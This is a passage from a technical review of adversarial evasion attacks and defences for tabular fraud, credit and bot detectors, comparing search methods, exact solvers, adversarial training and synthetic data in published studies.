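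Training at a wider budget didn't always help. The detector trained at a budget of 30, without card changes, was more robust to small attacks than those trained at wider budgets. The wider-budget attacks could use card resets and switches, which were so effective that the training examples probably contained few subtler disguises. An operator who trains for the worst case may therefore lose some protection against fraudsters who only adjust amounts and locations. Training at 65 and at 82 gave similar results, partly because both budgets allow the same kinds of change.

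### Many budgets, one search

Melo and colleagues tested each detector at budgets other than its own and showed that robustness carries over from one budget to another. They also claim that their model generalises well to new attacks, but those attacks use the same greedy search as the training attacks, only with different budgets. The validation attacks used to decide when to stop training also relied on greedy search. These tests therefore don't show whether the detector resists disguises that greedy search can't find.

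Greedy search stops when no single change lowers the score, so it could stall on a trained detector, as IFCM and AIS could on Taobao's. A combination of changes, such as a new card and a smaller amount, might still get past the detector. The large improvement may be mostly real, but a test with greedy search alone can't rule out that the search stalled.

Rajhans and Khawarev show how much the measured benefit of adversarial training can depend on the attack used in the test. They trained a random forest for intrusion detection on examples from Square Attack. Its average accuracy rose from 0.184 to 0.340 under that attack but stayed at 0.844 under HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions. HopSkipJump was much the weaker attack on this model, so the Square Attack result matters more. On the phishing data, adversarial training made a random forest slightly worse under all three attacks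 they tried, including the one used in training.

High robustness is more convincing when different search methods give similar results. Zaro attacked two tree-based intrusion detectors that had not been adversarially trained, using a coordinate search and a search that tries values on either side of the trees' split points. Detection stayed above 99% under both attacks at realistic budgets, and an exact solver confirmed that almost no evasions existed. Having other people write the attacks makes the test more adversarial. *Designing an attack-defense game* (2023) describes a competition on models of financial transactions with separate tracks for attack and defence, in which most attackers relied on brute force.

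As a basic check, Feedzai's team could have run its existing 500-attempt random search on the trained detectors, which would have tested combinations of changes that greedy search never reaches. The team could also have searched the combinations systematically. Without time shifts, a disguise can change the network details, the location and the amount, and can keep, reset or switch the card. That makes only 23 combinations, so an evaluator could search for the best values within each one and keep the lowest score. Melo and colleagues leave other search algorithms to future work.

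## Attacks that provably find the cheapest evasion

The greedy search used on Feedzai's detector can miss evasions, so its failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Other attacks examine the possible records in order of price or rule out large groups of them at once. If such an attack runs to completion without finding an evasion, none exists within the budget.

### Searching in order of price

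*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) represents the attacker's options as a graph. Each possible record is a node, and each change that turns one record into another is an edge with a cost. The attack starts at the original record and looks for the cheapest path to one that the detector accepts as legitimate.

A graph with four nodes illustrates the method. A payment scores 0.90, and the detector flags anything above 0.50. The fraudster can buy a new card for 5 or set up a new email address for 2. After setting up the new address, the fraudster can also change the device for another 2.

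| Record | Total price | Fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 |
| New email address | 2 | 0.88 |
| New email address and new device | 4 | 0.40 |
| New card | 5 | 0.30 |

An attacker who greedily makes the change that lowers the score most at each step buys the card and pays 5. Ranking the changes by how much they lower the score per unit of price leads to the same choice.

Uniform-cost search keeps a list of records it has reached but not yet examined, and always examines the cheapest one next. After it examines the original record, the list holds a record with a new email address, which costs 2, and a record with a new card, which costs 5. The search examines the email record, which the detector still flags, and adds a record with both the new address and a new device, which costs 4. That record is now the cheapest on the list, and it evades the detector, so the search stops.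 Further changes only add to the cost, so nothing left on the list could lead to an evasion for less than 4. With a budget of 3, the search would have stopped after the email record, which would prove that the fraudster can't afford any evasion.

The guarantee requires the search to rank records by their total price from the original. (A summary table in the paper gives only the price of the latest step. Under that rule, a path of three steps at 2 each would come before a single step at 5.)

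A* search reaches the same answer with less work. It ranks each record by the price so far plus an estimate of the remaining price. The estimate must never be too high, or A* may miss the cheapest evasion. If it were 4 instead of 2 for the email record, that record would rank at 6, and A* would return the new card at 5 even though changing the email and device costs only 4. A correct estimate can save time. If the device change did cost 4, the card would be the cheapest evasion, and A* would return it without examining the email record.

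For a linear detector such as logistic regression, it is easy to estimate how much change an attacker needs without overestimating it. If the raw score has to fall by 3 and one unit of change can lower it by at most 1.5, the attacker needs at least two units. Other detectors require more computation to ensure that the estimate is never too high.

Weighted A* multiplies the estimate by a number ε greater than 1. This speeds up the search but guarantees only that the evasion it finds costs at most ε times the minimum. If a search with ε = 5 finds an evasion that costs $50, the cheapest one costs between $10 and $50.

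### Exact prices for Twitter bots

Kulynych and colleagues tested these searches on a logistic regression model that detects Twitter bots with 88% accuracy. They attacked the 41 test accounts the model had classified as bots. On average, 2.2 changes were enough to make the model classify a bot as human, and 3.9 were enough to make it at least 75% confident. Uniform-cost search examined up to 32 times as many records as A*. With ε = 5, the search took about a thousandth of the time and still found the cheapest evasion for every account in the basic attack.

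A greedy version of A*, which keeps only the best record at each step, also found the cheapest evasion every time in the basic attack. Its high-confidence evasions cost at most 20% more than the cheapest ones. This is weak evidence for greedy search on other detectors. In a linear model, one feature's effect on the raw score doesn't depend on the others, so no feature changes lower the score only when made together. A neural network could still be vulnerable to such combinations after adversarial training.

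In a more realistic test, the attacker could buy tweets and replies at about $2 each, or likes and retweets at about $0.025 each, but could not delete anything. Uniform-cost search found evasions for 70% of the bots, at prices from $0.02 to $281.60 and an average of $35.70. For the other 30%, the search failed, which proved that no combination of these purchases would get the bot past the detector. Only 19% of the bots could get the detector to classify them as human with 75% confidence.

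The size of the graph limits these methods, mainly because it grows so quickly as features are added. Ten features with 20 values each produce about 10 trillion records. Kulynych and colleagues give an example with only two features, each of which can go up or down by up to 30 steps, and calculate that a full search would take 36 years at a billion nodes per second. But they count paths, which lead to only 3,721 different records, so a search that skips records it has already visited would finish almost immediately.

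### What the disguise costs and what the fraud earns

A single budget for all frauds ignores how much each one is worth. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, compare two kinds of attacker. A cost-bounded attacker spends at most ε on any disguise. A utility-bounded attacker wants a profit of at least τ, and therefore spends up to

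ε(x) = gain from x − τ

With τ = $50, this attacker would spend up to $1,950 to disguise a payment of $2,000, but only $10 on a payment of $60.

The experiments used three public data sets. IEEE-CIS contains about 600,000 financial transactions, and the attacker's gain is the transaction amount. The attacker can change the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the card type for $20. HomeCredit contains about 300,000 loan applications, and the attacker's gain is the credit amount. The attacker can change 28 of the 33 features, at prices from $0.10 for the hour of the application to $10,000 for one round of improving a credit score. The third data set contains about 3,400 Twitter accounts.

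An undefended detector can be easy to evade at these prices. TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, was about 76% accurate on IEEE-CIS, and the attack could disguise nearly all the test records. Each successful evasion earned the attacker $125 on average.

Graph search was too slow for adversarial training because each attack needs thousands of scores from the detector. Kireev and colleagues instead trained TabNet against 20 steps of PGD, after relaxing the problem so that the attack could follow gradients. In the relaxed version, a payment can be half debit card and half credit card, and half a change costs half as much as the full change. The training attack can still use any combination of changes the fraudster can afford, along with many that are impossible in practice.

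The relaxation matters a great deal on IEEE-CIS, where detectors were trained at budgets of $1, $3, $10 and $30. A real fraudster with $1 can change the device and the email domain. Changing the card costs $20, so a fraudster with $3 or $10 can do no more. The three smaller budgets therefore describe the same real attacker, and they produce different detectors only because the relaxation lets the training attack make a twentieth, a seventh or half of a card change. With $30, a real fraudster can afford every change on the list, for a total of $20.30.

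### How good was the test search?

To test the detectors, Kireev and colleagues used a greedy graph search that picks the change that lowers the score most per dollar. This search isn't guaranteed to find the cheapest evasion, so they checked it against uniform-cost search, which is. The greedy evasions cost 3% more than the cheapest ones on TabNet, and 80% more on average over all three types of model. The median greedy evasion cost the minimum, but a few cost more than 100 times as much.

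Prices can be compared only on records where the greedy search found an evasion, and its success rates on IEEE-CIS suggest that it missed evasions on other records. Averaged over the three models, it succeeded on 45.3% of records at a budget of $10, 56.6% at $30 and 68.2% with no limit. The last two figures should be equal, since $30 pays for every change. Unless the runs differed in some other way, the search at $30 missed about a sixth of the evasions it found with no limit. A variant with a different ranking rule succeeded on 55.6% of records at $30 but only 53.5% with no limit, although removing the limit should not lower a sound attack's success rate.

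Kireev and colleagues report checking greedy search against uniform-cost search only for ordinary models, but greedy search is most likely to stall on an adversarially trained detector. An exact search would have been fairly easy on IEEE-CIS because only three fields can be changed.

### Adversarial training against a profit-seeking attacker

The adversarially trained detectors were compared with two simple baselines, an ordinary model and a model that ignores every feature the attacker can change. These attacks can't affect the second model, so adversarial training is only worthwhile if it produces a more accurate detector than that one.

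| Data set | Ordinary model | Model without changeable features | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| HomeCredit | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |

On the Twitter data, ignoring those features lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, so adversarial training had almost nothing to gain. On IEEE-CIS, ignoring them lowered accuracy by seven points, but training at $30 lost too much of that accuracy, and Kireev and colleagues conclude that ignoring the features is the better choice there. This makes sense because a detector that resists every possible change to three fields can make little use of them.

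Training at a fixed cost worked well against attackers with the same kind of budget. On both data sets, these attackers made a profit only if they spent more than the developer had assumed. But the training did little against profit-seeking attackers on HomeCredit, who made a higher average profit per successful evasion against the detector trained at a budget of $4,000 than against the ordinary model. That average can rise because less profitable evasions no longer succeed, but this helps a lender little if large loans still get through.

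Against profit-seeking attackers, training with a budget tied to the attacker's gain consistently gave more robustness than fixed-cost training at the same accuracy. Neither was clearly better against cost-bounded attackers. On HomeCredit, training that assumed the attacker wanted at least $1 million profit cut attack success by 40% with no loss of accuracy. On IEEE-CIS, the advantage became less predictable when the attacker could also change the transaction amount, which the training had treated as fixed.

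All these results come from the greedy search. They are good evidence that the choice of budget matters, because the same search found large differences between the two kinds of training. The exact robustness of any one detector is less certain.

### The smallest evasion of a tree ensemble

Decision trees allow a different kind of exact attack, because all values of a feature between two neighbouring thresholds have the same effect on the output. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) uses this to express evasion as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

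The program has a variable for each question in the trees, set to 1 for yes and 0 for no. Other variables record which final group the record reaches in each tree. Constraints keep the answers consistent, so that an amount can't be both below 50 and above 80. Another constraint requires the total score to fall on the legitimate side, and the solver minimises the price of the changes.

Consider a payment of 90 euros at 3 a.m. and two trees with one question each. The first tree adds 2 to the score if the amount is above 80 and subtracts 1 otherwise. The second adds 1.5 if the time is before 6 a.m. and subtracts 1 otherwise. The detector flags the payment if the total is zero or more. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two answers, and charge the fraudster 1 for each euro and each hour. The problem is then

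minimise 10(1 − p₁) + 3(1 − p₂), subject to 3p₁ + 2.5p₂ < 2

Only p₁ = p₂ = 0 satisfies the constraint, so the cheapest evasion is to lower the amount to 80 and wait until 6 a.m., which costs 13.

With thousands of questions, the solver can't try every combination of answers. It first lets the answers be fractions, which makes the problem much easier. Here, that gives p₁ = 2/3, p₂ = 0 and a cost of 6.33. No real payment has fractional answers, but allowing them can only lower the minimum cost, so every real evasion costs at least 6.33. The solver then fixes one answer at a time to 0 or 1, recalculates the bound for each resulting branch, and discards any branch that can't beat the best evasion found so far. If no branch contains an evasion, none exists.

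Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any input gets a positive score from a tree ensemble is NP-complete. Such problems are widely believed to have no method that is fast in every case. In practice, exact attacks can often handle trees built by ordinary training.

They also hardened boosted trees by adding evasions from a faster, inexact attack in every round of training. This made a model that recognised handwritten digits much harder to evade, with no loss of accuracy. But Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* that training against attacks that changed few features made the model weaker against attacks that limited the total size of the changes. An exact attack under a different type of limit can therefore expose a failure that a test under the original type would miss.

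### Trees built for a price list

Chen and colleagues changed how the training algorithm chooses each tree's splits instead of training on attacked examples, because the exact attack can take up to an hour per record. Experts rate how hard it is to raise or lower each feature, and the ratings determine how far the attacker may move it. For each possible threshold, the algorithm identifies the training records that could cross it and assigns each one to the side that makes the split worse. It then picks the threshold whose worst-case split is best.

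The test used links posted by Twitter spammers, with 25 features and 19 versions of the limits. The attacker knew the prices behind those limits and used mixed-integer programming to find the cheapest evasion. Features run from 0 to 1, so a price of 0.10 corresponds to moving one easily changed feature by a tenth of its range. In the table, "equal limits" is an earlier training method that lets every feature move equally far. The last two columns give the average price of evasion under two price lists.

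| Training | Accuracy | False positives | Price list 1 | Price list 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Equal limits of 0.03 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Equal limits of 0.05 | 94.51% | 7.27% | 0.133 | 0.109 |
| Equal limits of 0.10 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 | 0.133 |
| List 1, moderate limits | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 | 0.078 |
| List 1, widest limits | 93.85% | 9.62% | 0.034 | 0.025 |
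| List 2, narrowest limits | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.104 | 0.090 |

The best cost-aware model raised the cost of evasion by a factor of 10.6, from 0.010 to 0.106. Because the attack is exact, a weak search can't explain the difference. Model size might explain some of it, since the ordinary model had 30 trees of depth 8 and the robust models had 150 trees of depth 24.

The advantage of knowing the price list is limited. The models trained with equal limits of 0.05 and 0.10 were harder to evade than all 19 cost-aware models under every price list tested, but they raised more false alarms. The cost-aware method offers a better compromise, as the last row of the table shows when compared with equal limits of 0.03. Preparing for a stronger attacker could also backfire. Making the limits on the first list four times wider lowered the price of evasion from 0.099 to 0.034.

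On one of the general data sets used to test the basic algorithm, a robust random forest was 92% accurate and almost four times as hard to evade as an ordinary one. But 90% of the records belonged to the common class, and the robust forest seldom predicted the rare one. A fraud detector with that fault would be nearly useless despite its robustness, because it would seldom flag fraud.

### Closing the gap from both sides

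An attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, and a verifier adds a lower bound by proving for individual records that no allowed change evades the detector. Suppose a detector catches 1,000 frauds, an attack evades it on 300 of them, and a verifier proves 550 others safe. True robustness is then between 55% and 70%, with 150 frauds unresolved. An exact method resolves every fraud if it has time to finish.

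A lower bound on robustness is particularly useful for judging adversarial training because attacks alone can't guarantee a minimum benefit. The evaluator needs the bound for only the trained detector. If an attack shows that the ordinary detector's robustness is at most 25%, and a verifier shows that the trained detector's is at least 55%, then training added at least 30 percentage points, and a better attack on the trained detector can't overturn that conclusion.

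The same approach can give a lower bound on average precision. The evaluator fixes the budget and uses the solver to find the lowest score an attacker can reach, instead of fixing the threshold and finding the cheapest evasion. If the solver runs out of time, it usually still provides a lower bound on that score, which the evaluator can use instead.

The size of model that an exact attack can handle depends heavily on the data. Chen and colleagues ran the exact attack on 1,000 boosted trees of depth 6 with 784 features, but only for 100 test records. With 80 trees of depth 5 and eight features, they attacked 5,000 records. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds across its data sets. Times grew exponentially with model size, and random forests took about ten times as long as boosted trees. Exact testing on a sample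 of frauds is therefore plausible for an ensemble of a few hundred shallow trees. Exact methods for neural networks become impractical at smaller model sizes, as Wong and colleagues found with small image classifiers.

Most of these checks concern robustness around particular records. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) considers global robustness, which requires that the allowed changes never alter the classification of any possible input. This is too strict for most fraud detectors, because some payment always lies close to the threshold. That is one reason to measure how much of the input space fails, rather than only whether any of it does. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) also takes a quantitative approach.

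### Guarantees for the assumed attacker

A proof covers only the changes included in the model of the attacker. If the evaluator includes impossible changes, a proof of safety still holds, but the evasions found may be impossible in practice, and the lower bound on the price of evasion may be too loose to be useful. Kulynych and colleagues found that ignoring which accounts were possible gave minimum prices up to 26 times too low for the basic attack and up to 486 times too low for the high-confidence attack. If the evaluator leaves out changes that fraudsters can make, the evasions found are real, but the proof of safety no longer holds.

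Kireev and colleagues note that dividing continuous features into a coarser grid makes the search faster but may skip evasions between the grid's points. For tree models, the search avoids this problem if the grid includes a value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds. Features that depend on one another are harder to handle, and Kireev and colleagues avoided them. An exact attack on Feedzai's boosted trees would need constraints that reproduce how the counts and sums are calculated. Otherwise, its proofs would cover payments that can't occur.

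The prices need not be exact. Kireev and colleagues point out that a defender only needs a lower bound on what each change costs the attacker, because a detector that resists an attacker with low costs also resists one with higher costs. Overestimating these costs is dangerous. On IEEE-CIS, for example, a proof that no evasion costs less than $10 would rest on the assumption that switching to a different card costs $20, which is too high for a fraudster with a stock of stolen cards.

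## Credit scoring: gradient, evolutionary and combined attacks under domain constraints

Exact attacks are practical only on small neural networks, so evaluators of larger ones use faster searches that may miss evasions. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compares several such searches on four data sets whose records must obey domain constraints. The data set closest to fraud detection, LCLD, comes from the loan records of the American online lender Lending Club.

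LCLD concerns default risk, not fraud. It contains about 1.22 million loans that Lending Club granted, a fifth of which it later wrote off. A network predicts from the application whether the borrower will repay, and the attack alters a rejected application until the network accepts it. Unlike a disguised fraud, which is still fraud, an altered application may carry a different risk. If the attack lowers the amount requested, for example, the borrower may be able to repay, and the network would be right to accept the loan. The experiments count every acceptance as an evasion, so they are better for comparing attacks than for estimating a lender's losses.

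Simonetto and colleagues attacked only loans that ended in default. Robust accuracy here is therefore recall, the share of these loans that the network still rejects under attack. It does not measure how many good borrowers the network rejects.

### Four types of domain constraint

| Type | Rule | Example | How a gradient attack obeys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immutable feature | The attacker can't change it | The 19 features that Lending Club controls | Sets their gradients to zero |
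| Range | The value stays within bounds | No value outside those in the training data | Resets the value to the nearest bound |
| Type | The value is continuous, a whole number or a category | No application lists 2.5 open accounts | Rounds back towards the original value |
| Relation | Several features must agree | Open accounts can't outnumber total accounts | Adds a penalty or recalculates a feature |

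Relations cause the most trouble. LCLD has ten of them, and seven are non-linear. A loan's monthly instalment shows what a non-linear relation looks like. For an amount P, a monthly interest rate r and a term of n months, it is

instalment = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month for 36 months has a monthly instalment of about 332. If an attack lowers the amount to 9,000 but leaves the instalment at 332, the application is inconsistent, because the instalment should be about 299.

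The attacks turn each relation into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows as the record moves further from obeying it. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, an earlier preprint by Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), lists the conversions. The rule a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), and a = b becomes |a − b|. For example, an application with 12 open accounts but 10 accounts in total has a penalty of 2. If a record must obey two rules, their penalties are added, but if it must obey only one of the two, the smaller penalty is used.

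The perturbation budget is an L2 distance of 0.5, which has no obvious meaning in money or effort. It may also rule out some easy changes, such as stating a different purpose for the loan. The data represent each category as a separate 0-or-1 input, so switching categories changes two inputs by 1 each, a distance of 1.41. This exceeds the budget unless the attack rescales these inputs.

### CPGD and MOEVA

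Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues introduced the first two attacks in 2021. Constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD) is PGD with the penalties built into the quantity that it maximises:

prediction loss − sum of penalties

Because a single number combines both aims, the attack can improve on one while getting worse on the other. It may finish with a valid application that the network still rejects, or an accepted one that breaks a rule, and neither counts as an evasion.

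The printed step sizes are also very small. With ten iterations, the first step is a tenth of the budget and each later step is a tenth of the one before. If the attack scales every gradient to length one, as in the 2023 preprint, it can move at most 0.056 in total, about a ninth of the budget.

MOEVA, the multi-objective evolutionary adversarial attack, uses a genetic algorithm instead of gradients:

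1. Create a population of altered copies of the application.
2. Combine and randomly change copies to produce 100 new ones.
3. Give every copy three scores: the network's probability for the correct answer, the distance from the original, and the total penalty.
4. Keep the best 200 copies and return to step 2, for 100 rounds.

The algorithm compares copies on all three scores without adding them together. A copy that fools the network but breaks a rule can survive alongside one that satisfies every rule but doesn't quite fool the network, and a later copy may combine the useful parts of both. This approach requires about 10,000 scores from the network per application.

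### CAPGD and CAA

Constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD) keeps CPGD's penalised loss but searches differently:

1. Start once from the original application and once from a random point within the budget.
2. Take a gradient step. The first is twice the budget, and later steps shrink by the rule that Croce and Hein designed for Auto-PGD.
3. Add momentum by moving three quarters of the way to the new point and adding a quarter of the previous move.
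4. Repair the application by recalculating every feature that a rule determines exactly, such as an instalment.
5. Return to step 2, for ten iterations.

Simonetto and colleagues removed parts of the attack one at a time. Removing the repair step mattered only on LCLD, where it raised the robust accuracy of one network, TabNet, from 6.3% to 30.4%. TabNet's robust accuracy rose to 33.1% when the attack no longer started from the original application. For another network, TabTransformer, the adaptive step size mattered most, and removing it raised robust accuracy from 27.1% to 44.4%.

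The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) runs CAPGD on every application, then runs MOEVA on those where CAPGD failed. CAA succeeds on an application if either attack does, which is the record-by-record scoring that Carlini and colleagues recommend. Running CAPGD first saves time because it is much faster than MOEVA. On RLN, a third network, CAA took 10 seconds and MOEVA alone took 50.

"Adaptive" in both names refers only to the step size, not to tuning against a particular defence.

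### Five ordinary networks

Of the five networks, TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, which weighs features against one another. RLN learns how strongly to restrain each weight, STG learns which features to ignore, and VIME first learns to fill in missing values. All five rank loans about equally well, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.72, slightly below that of boosted trees.

The table gives robust accuracy on LCLD in per cent. BF* is the greedy graph search that Kireev and colleagues used for testing.

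| Network | No attack | CPGD | BF* | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 61.1 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 52.6 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 49.0 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Under CAA, four of the five networks rejected fewer than 8% of the loans that defaulted. An evaluator who ran only CPGD would have concluded that all five were completely robust.

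The two parts of CAA also rank the networks differently. Under MOEVA, VIME looks far more robust than TabNet, at 24.1% against 0.8%, but under CAPGD, TabNet looks slightly better. Only CAPGD found evasions for 477 records, only MOEVA for 953, and only BF* for five. These counts apparently cover all four data sets. The five records were enough to give BF* the lowest figure for STG.

STG's true robustness may be lower than 53.6%. When Simonetto and colleagues doubled the budget to 1.0, CAA lowered STG's accuracy to 38.5%, but at a budget of 5.0 accuracy rose to 48.9%. The attack must therefore have missed many evasions at the larger budget. The same problem appeared with TabTransformer, whose accuracy rose from 2.2% at 1.0 to 7.1% at 5.0.

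### Invalid records and a change of implementation

Simonetto and colleagues count an application produced by an attack as correctly classified if it breaks a rule. This is reasonable, since nobody could submit such an application, but it makes a model look more robust than it is when the attack ignores the rules. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) measured the size of this effect in *Tabular Bench*. Their benchmark for neural networks on tabular data, TabularBench, also includes attacks that ignore the relations between features. On LCLD these attacks left every ordinary network at its original accuracy, including RLN, which CAA defeats every time, so filtering out invalid records after an attack is no substitute for searching for valid ones during it.

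CPGD does take the rules into account, so it must have failed for another reason. In the 2023 preprint, CPGD lowered RLN's accuracy on LCLD to 1.9%, but in the 2024 paper it had no effect. On a data set of phishing web addresses, RLN kept 21.7% accuracy under CPGD in the preprint and 92.8% in the later paper. RLN's accuracy on that data set under MOEVA was 23.6% both times, so the network was probably the same and the implementation of CPGD had changed. The 2024 paper doesn't explain the difference. CAPGD's advantage over CPGD may therefore be partly due to how CPGD was implemented.

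### Adversarial training on LCLD

Simonetto and colleagues then trained each network on PGD examples and attacked it with CAA. The last two columns of the table show the share of good borrowers that each network rejects without an attack, calculated from the overall accuracy and recall in TabularBench. In each pair of columns, the first is for the ordinary network and the second for the adversarially trained one. All figures are percentages.

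| Network | Defaults caught, no attack: ordinary | Trained | Defaults caught under CAA: ordinary | Trained | Good borrowers rejected: ordinary | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 73.9 | 7.9 | 70.3 | 38 | 45 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 69.5 | 0.0 | 63.0 | 37 | 39 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 65.5 | 2.4 | 10.4 | 36 | 35 |
| STG | 66.4 | 15.6 | 53.6 | 12.1 | 36 | 6 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 35 | 0 |

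RLN improved most clearly. Under attack, it went from catching none of the defaults to catching 63.0%, while its rejection rate for good borrowers rose by only about 2 percentage points. TabTransformer improved by about as much, but part of its improvement came from rejecting more applications of every kind. VIME remained easy to fool.

Much of the apparent collapse of STG and TabNet may be due to their thresholds. Their AUROCs fell only from 0.709 to 0.679 and from 0.722 to 0.656, so both still rank risky loans above safe ones fairly often. A lender could lower the threshold until each network rejected as many good borrowers as before. The robustness test would then need repeating, because attacks would have to reach a different score.

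The opposite shift makes a useless network look robust. TabularBench includes a TabNet that predicts default for every LCLD loan, so no attack can change its prediction and its robust accuracy is 100%. Simonetto and colleagues leave such extreme cases out of their main charts, but milder ones remain. On the phishing data, adversarial training raised TabNet's robust accuracy from 11.0% to 91.8%, but the trained network flagged 59% of legitimate addresses. Setting each network's threshold to give the same false-positive rate would remove this distortion.

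### How the choice of attack changes the measured benefit

The 2023 preprint gives separate results for each attack on three of the networks, before and after adversarial training. In that version, CAA ran CPGD, CAPGD and MOEVA in turn. These are the robust accuracies on LCLD for two of those three networks.

| Network | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer, ordinary | 58.4% | 47.7% | 15.0% | 13.5% |
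| TabTransformer, trained | 72.9% | 73.5% | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| Measured benefit (points) | 14.5 | 25.8 | 56.3 | 57.3 |
| VIME, ordinary | 13.7% | 36.9% | 26.9% | 6.6% |
| VIME, trained | 25.3% | 51.7% | 22.6% | 14.7% |
| Measured benefit (points) | 11.6 | 14.8 | −4.3 | 8.1 |

For VIME, whether adversarial training appears to help or hurt depends on the attack. In tests with MOEVA alone, it seems to have made the network slightly worse. In tests with CAPGD alone, it seems to have helped, and the trained network still caught more than half the defaults. Under the combined attack, the benefit is small and the trained network catches about one default in seven.

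Weaker attacks understated the benefit of adversarial training for TabTransformer, as with Taobao's detector. The results of the four attacks, including the gradient-free MOEVA, differ by less than three points on the adversarially trained network, which supports the claim that training helped.

### Longer searches

A model that resists a short search can fail under a longer one. One of the four data sets, CTU, contains network traffic from computers infected with malware. Gradient attacks had no effect on any of the five ordinary neural networks on this data set, and RLN still caught 94.0% of the malicious traffic after 100 rounds of MOEVA. Its detection rate fell to 24.1% after 200 rounds and to zero after 1,000. VIME's detection rate fell from 40.8% to 0.2%. TabTransformer and STG still caught about 95% after 1,000 rounds.

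After adversarial training, RLN caught 97.1% of the malicious traffic under CAA with 100 rounds. The ordinary network did nearly as well with 100 rounds, so this figure is weak evidence of robustness. The 1,000-round tests in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* covered only ordinary networks.

In TabularBench, Simonetto and colleagues partly fill this gap by attacking hardened networks with up to 1,000 rounds of MOEVA and up to 100 gradient iterations instead of ten. Their charts show that the best networks trained on both attacked and synthetic records stayed robust under the longer searches. Allowing larger changes to the records did more damage. On the phishing data, with ten times the usual budget for changes, the accuracy under attack of TabNet with adversarial training alone fell to zero, while the best version that also used synthetic records stayed above 40%.

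In the 2023 preprint by Simonetto and colleagues, longer searches on LCLD made little difference to either ordinary or adversarially trained networks. The large gains for RLN and TabTransformer are therefore unlikely to come from stopping MOEVA too early, but they could still come from a search that gets stuck, which extra rounds may not fix. CAA did slightly worse on the ordinary TabTransformer with 1,000 rounds than with 100, leaving it at 10.5% instead of 7.9%.

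CAA could be improved with little extra work by passing CAPGD's failed attempts to MOEVA. It currently discards them and gives MOEVA the original application. Some of them may be close to an evasion, and MOEVA, a genetic algorithm, could include them in its first population.

### Training on impossible records

The training examples in the 2023 preprint came from PGD without the domain constraints, so many of them may have been applications that nobody could submit. Such examples take little compute to generate. Valid examples take more, and examples made by manipulating real objects, such as working malware, take the most. The preprint's ranking comes from 2022 work by Dyrmishi and colleagues on text, malware and botnet detection.

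Simonetto and colleagues conclude that the examples that take the least computation to generate are sufficient for training. Their results for RLN and TabTransformer on LCLD show that such examples can protect a network against valid attacks, but VIME's 14.7% shows that they don't always do so. Because the figures compare this training only with ordinary training, they don't show whether valid examples would have protected VIME better.

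In theory, training on impossible examples should help, because a network that resists every change within a budget also resists the valid ones. This holds only if the training budget is at least as large as the test budget, and here it was far smaller. The preprint gives a training budget of 4/255, or about 0.016. Even if that limit applied separately to each of LCLD's 47 inputs, the largest change would have an L2 size of only 0.11, compared with 0.5 in the test. RLN and TabTransformer must therefore have gained protection against changes much larger than those used in training, although nothing guaranteed this.

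### Adding synthetic records

TabularBench tested whether synthetic data makes adversarial training more reliable. It trained more than 200 models, combining the five networks with six ways of generating extra records, with and without adversarial training. Most generators are neural networks that learn to imitate real records. The simplest, Cutmix, combines half the features of one record with half the features of another from the same class.

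On LCLD, VIME caught 66.1% of defaults under CAA after adversarial training with added synthetic records from a generator called TVAE, compared with 10.4% after adversarial training alone. It also rejected more good borrowers, 39% instead of 35%, but that increase is too small to explain the gain. The synthetic records did not help on their own, since VIME trained on them without attacked examples caught only 0.7% of defaults.

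The same approach can do harm. RLN's robust accuracy after adversarial training was 63.0%. TVAE records raised it to 64.3%, but records from another generator, GOGGLE, lowered it to 32.0%. No generator was best for every network, and Cutmix often matched or outperformed the complex generators.

Simonetto and colleagues also found that accuracy with and without an attack became more closely related after adversarial training. On LCLD, the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.76. Both accuracies are recall at a fixed threshold, so a network that rejects more applications tends to score higher on both. STG with records from the generator CTGAN had a robust accuracy of 81.2%, one of the highest on LCLD, but it also rejected 58% of good borrowers. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a developer can choose a robust network by its ordinary accuracy.

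### Foundation models for tabular data

A tabular foundation model is a newer kind of model that developers train in advance on large numbers of synthetic tables. The lender gives it a new application and a set of labelled past loans, called the context, and the model predicts the outcome without changing its weights.

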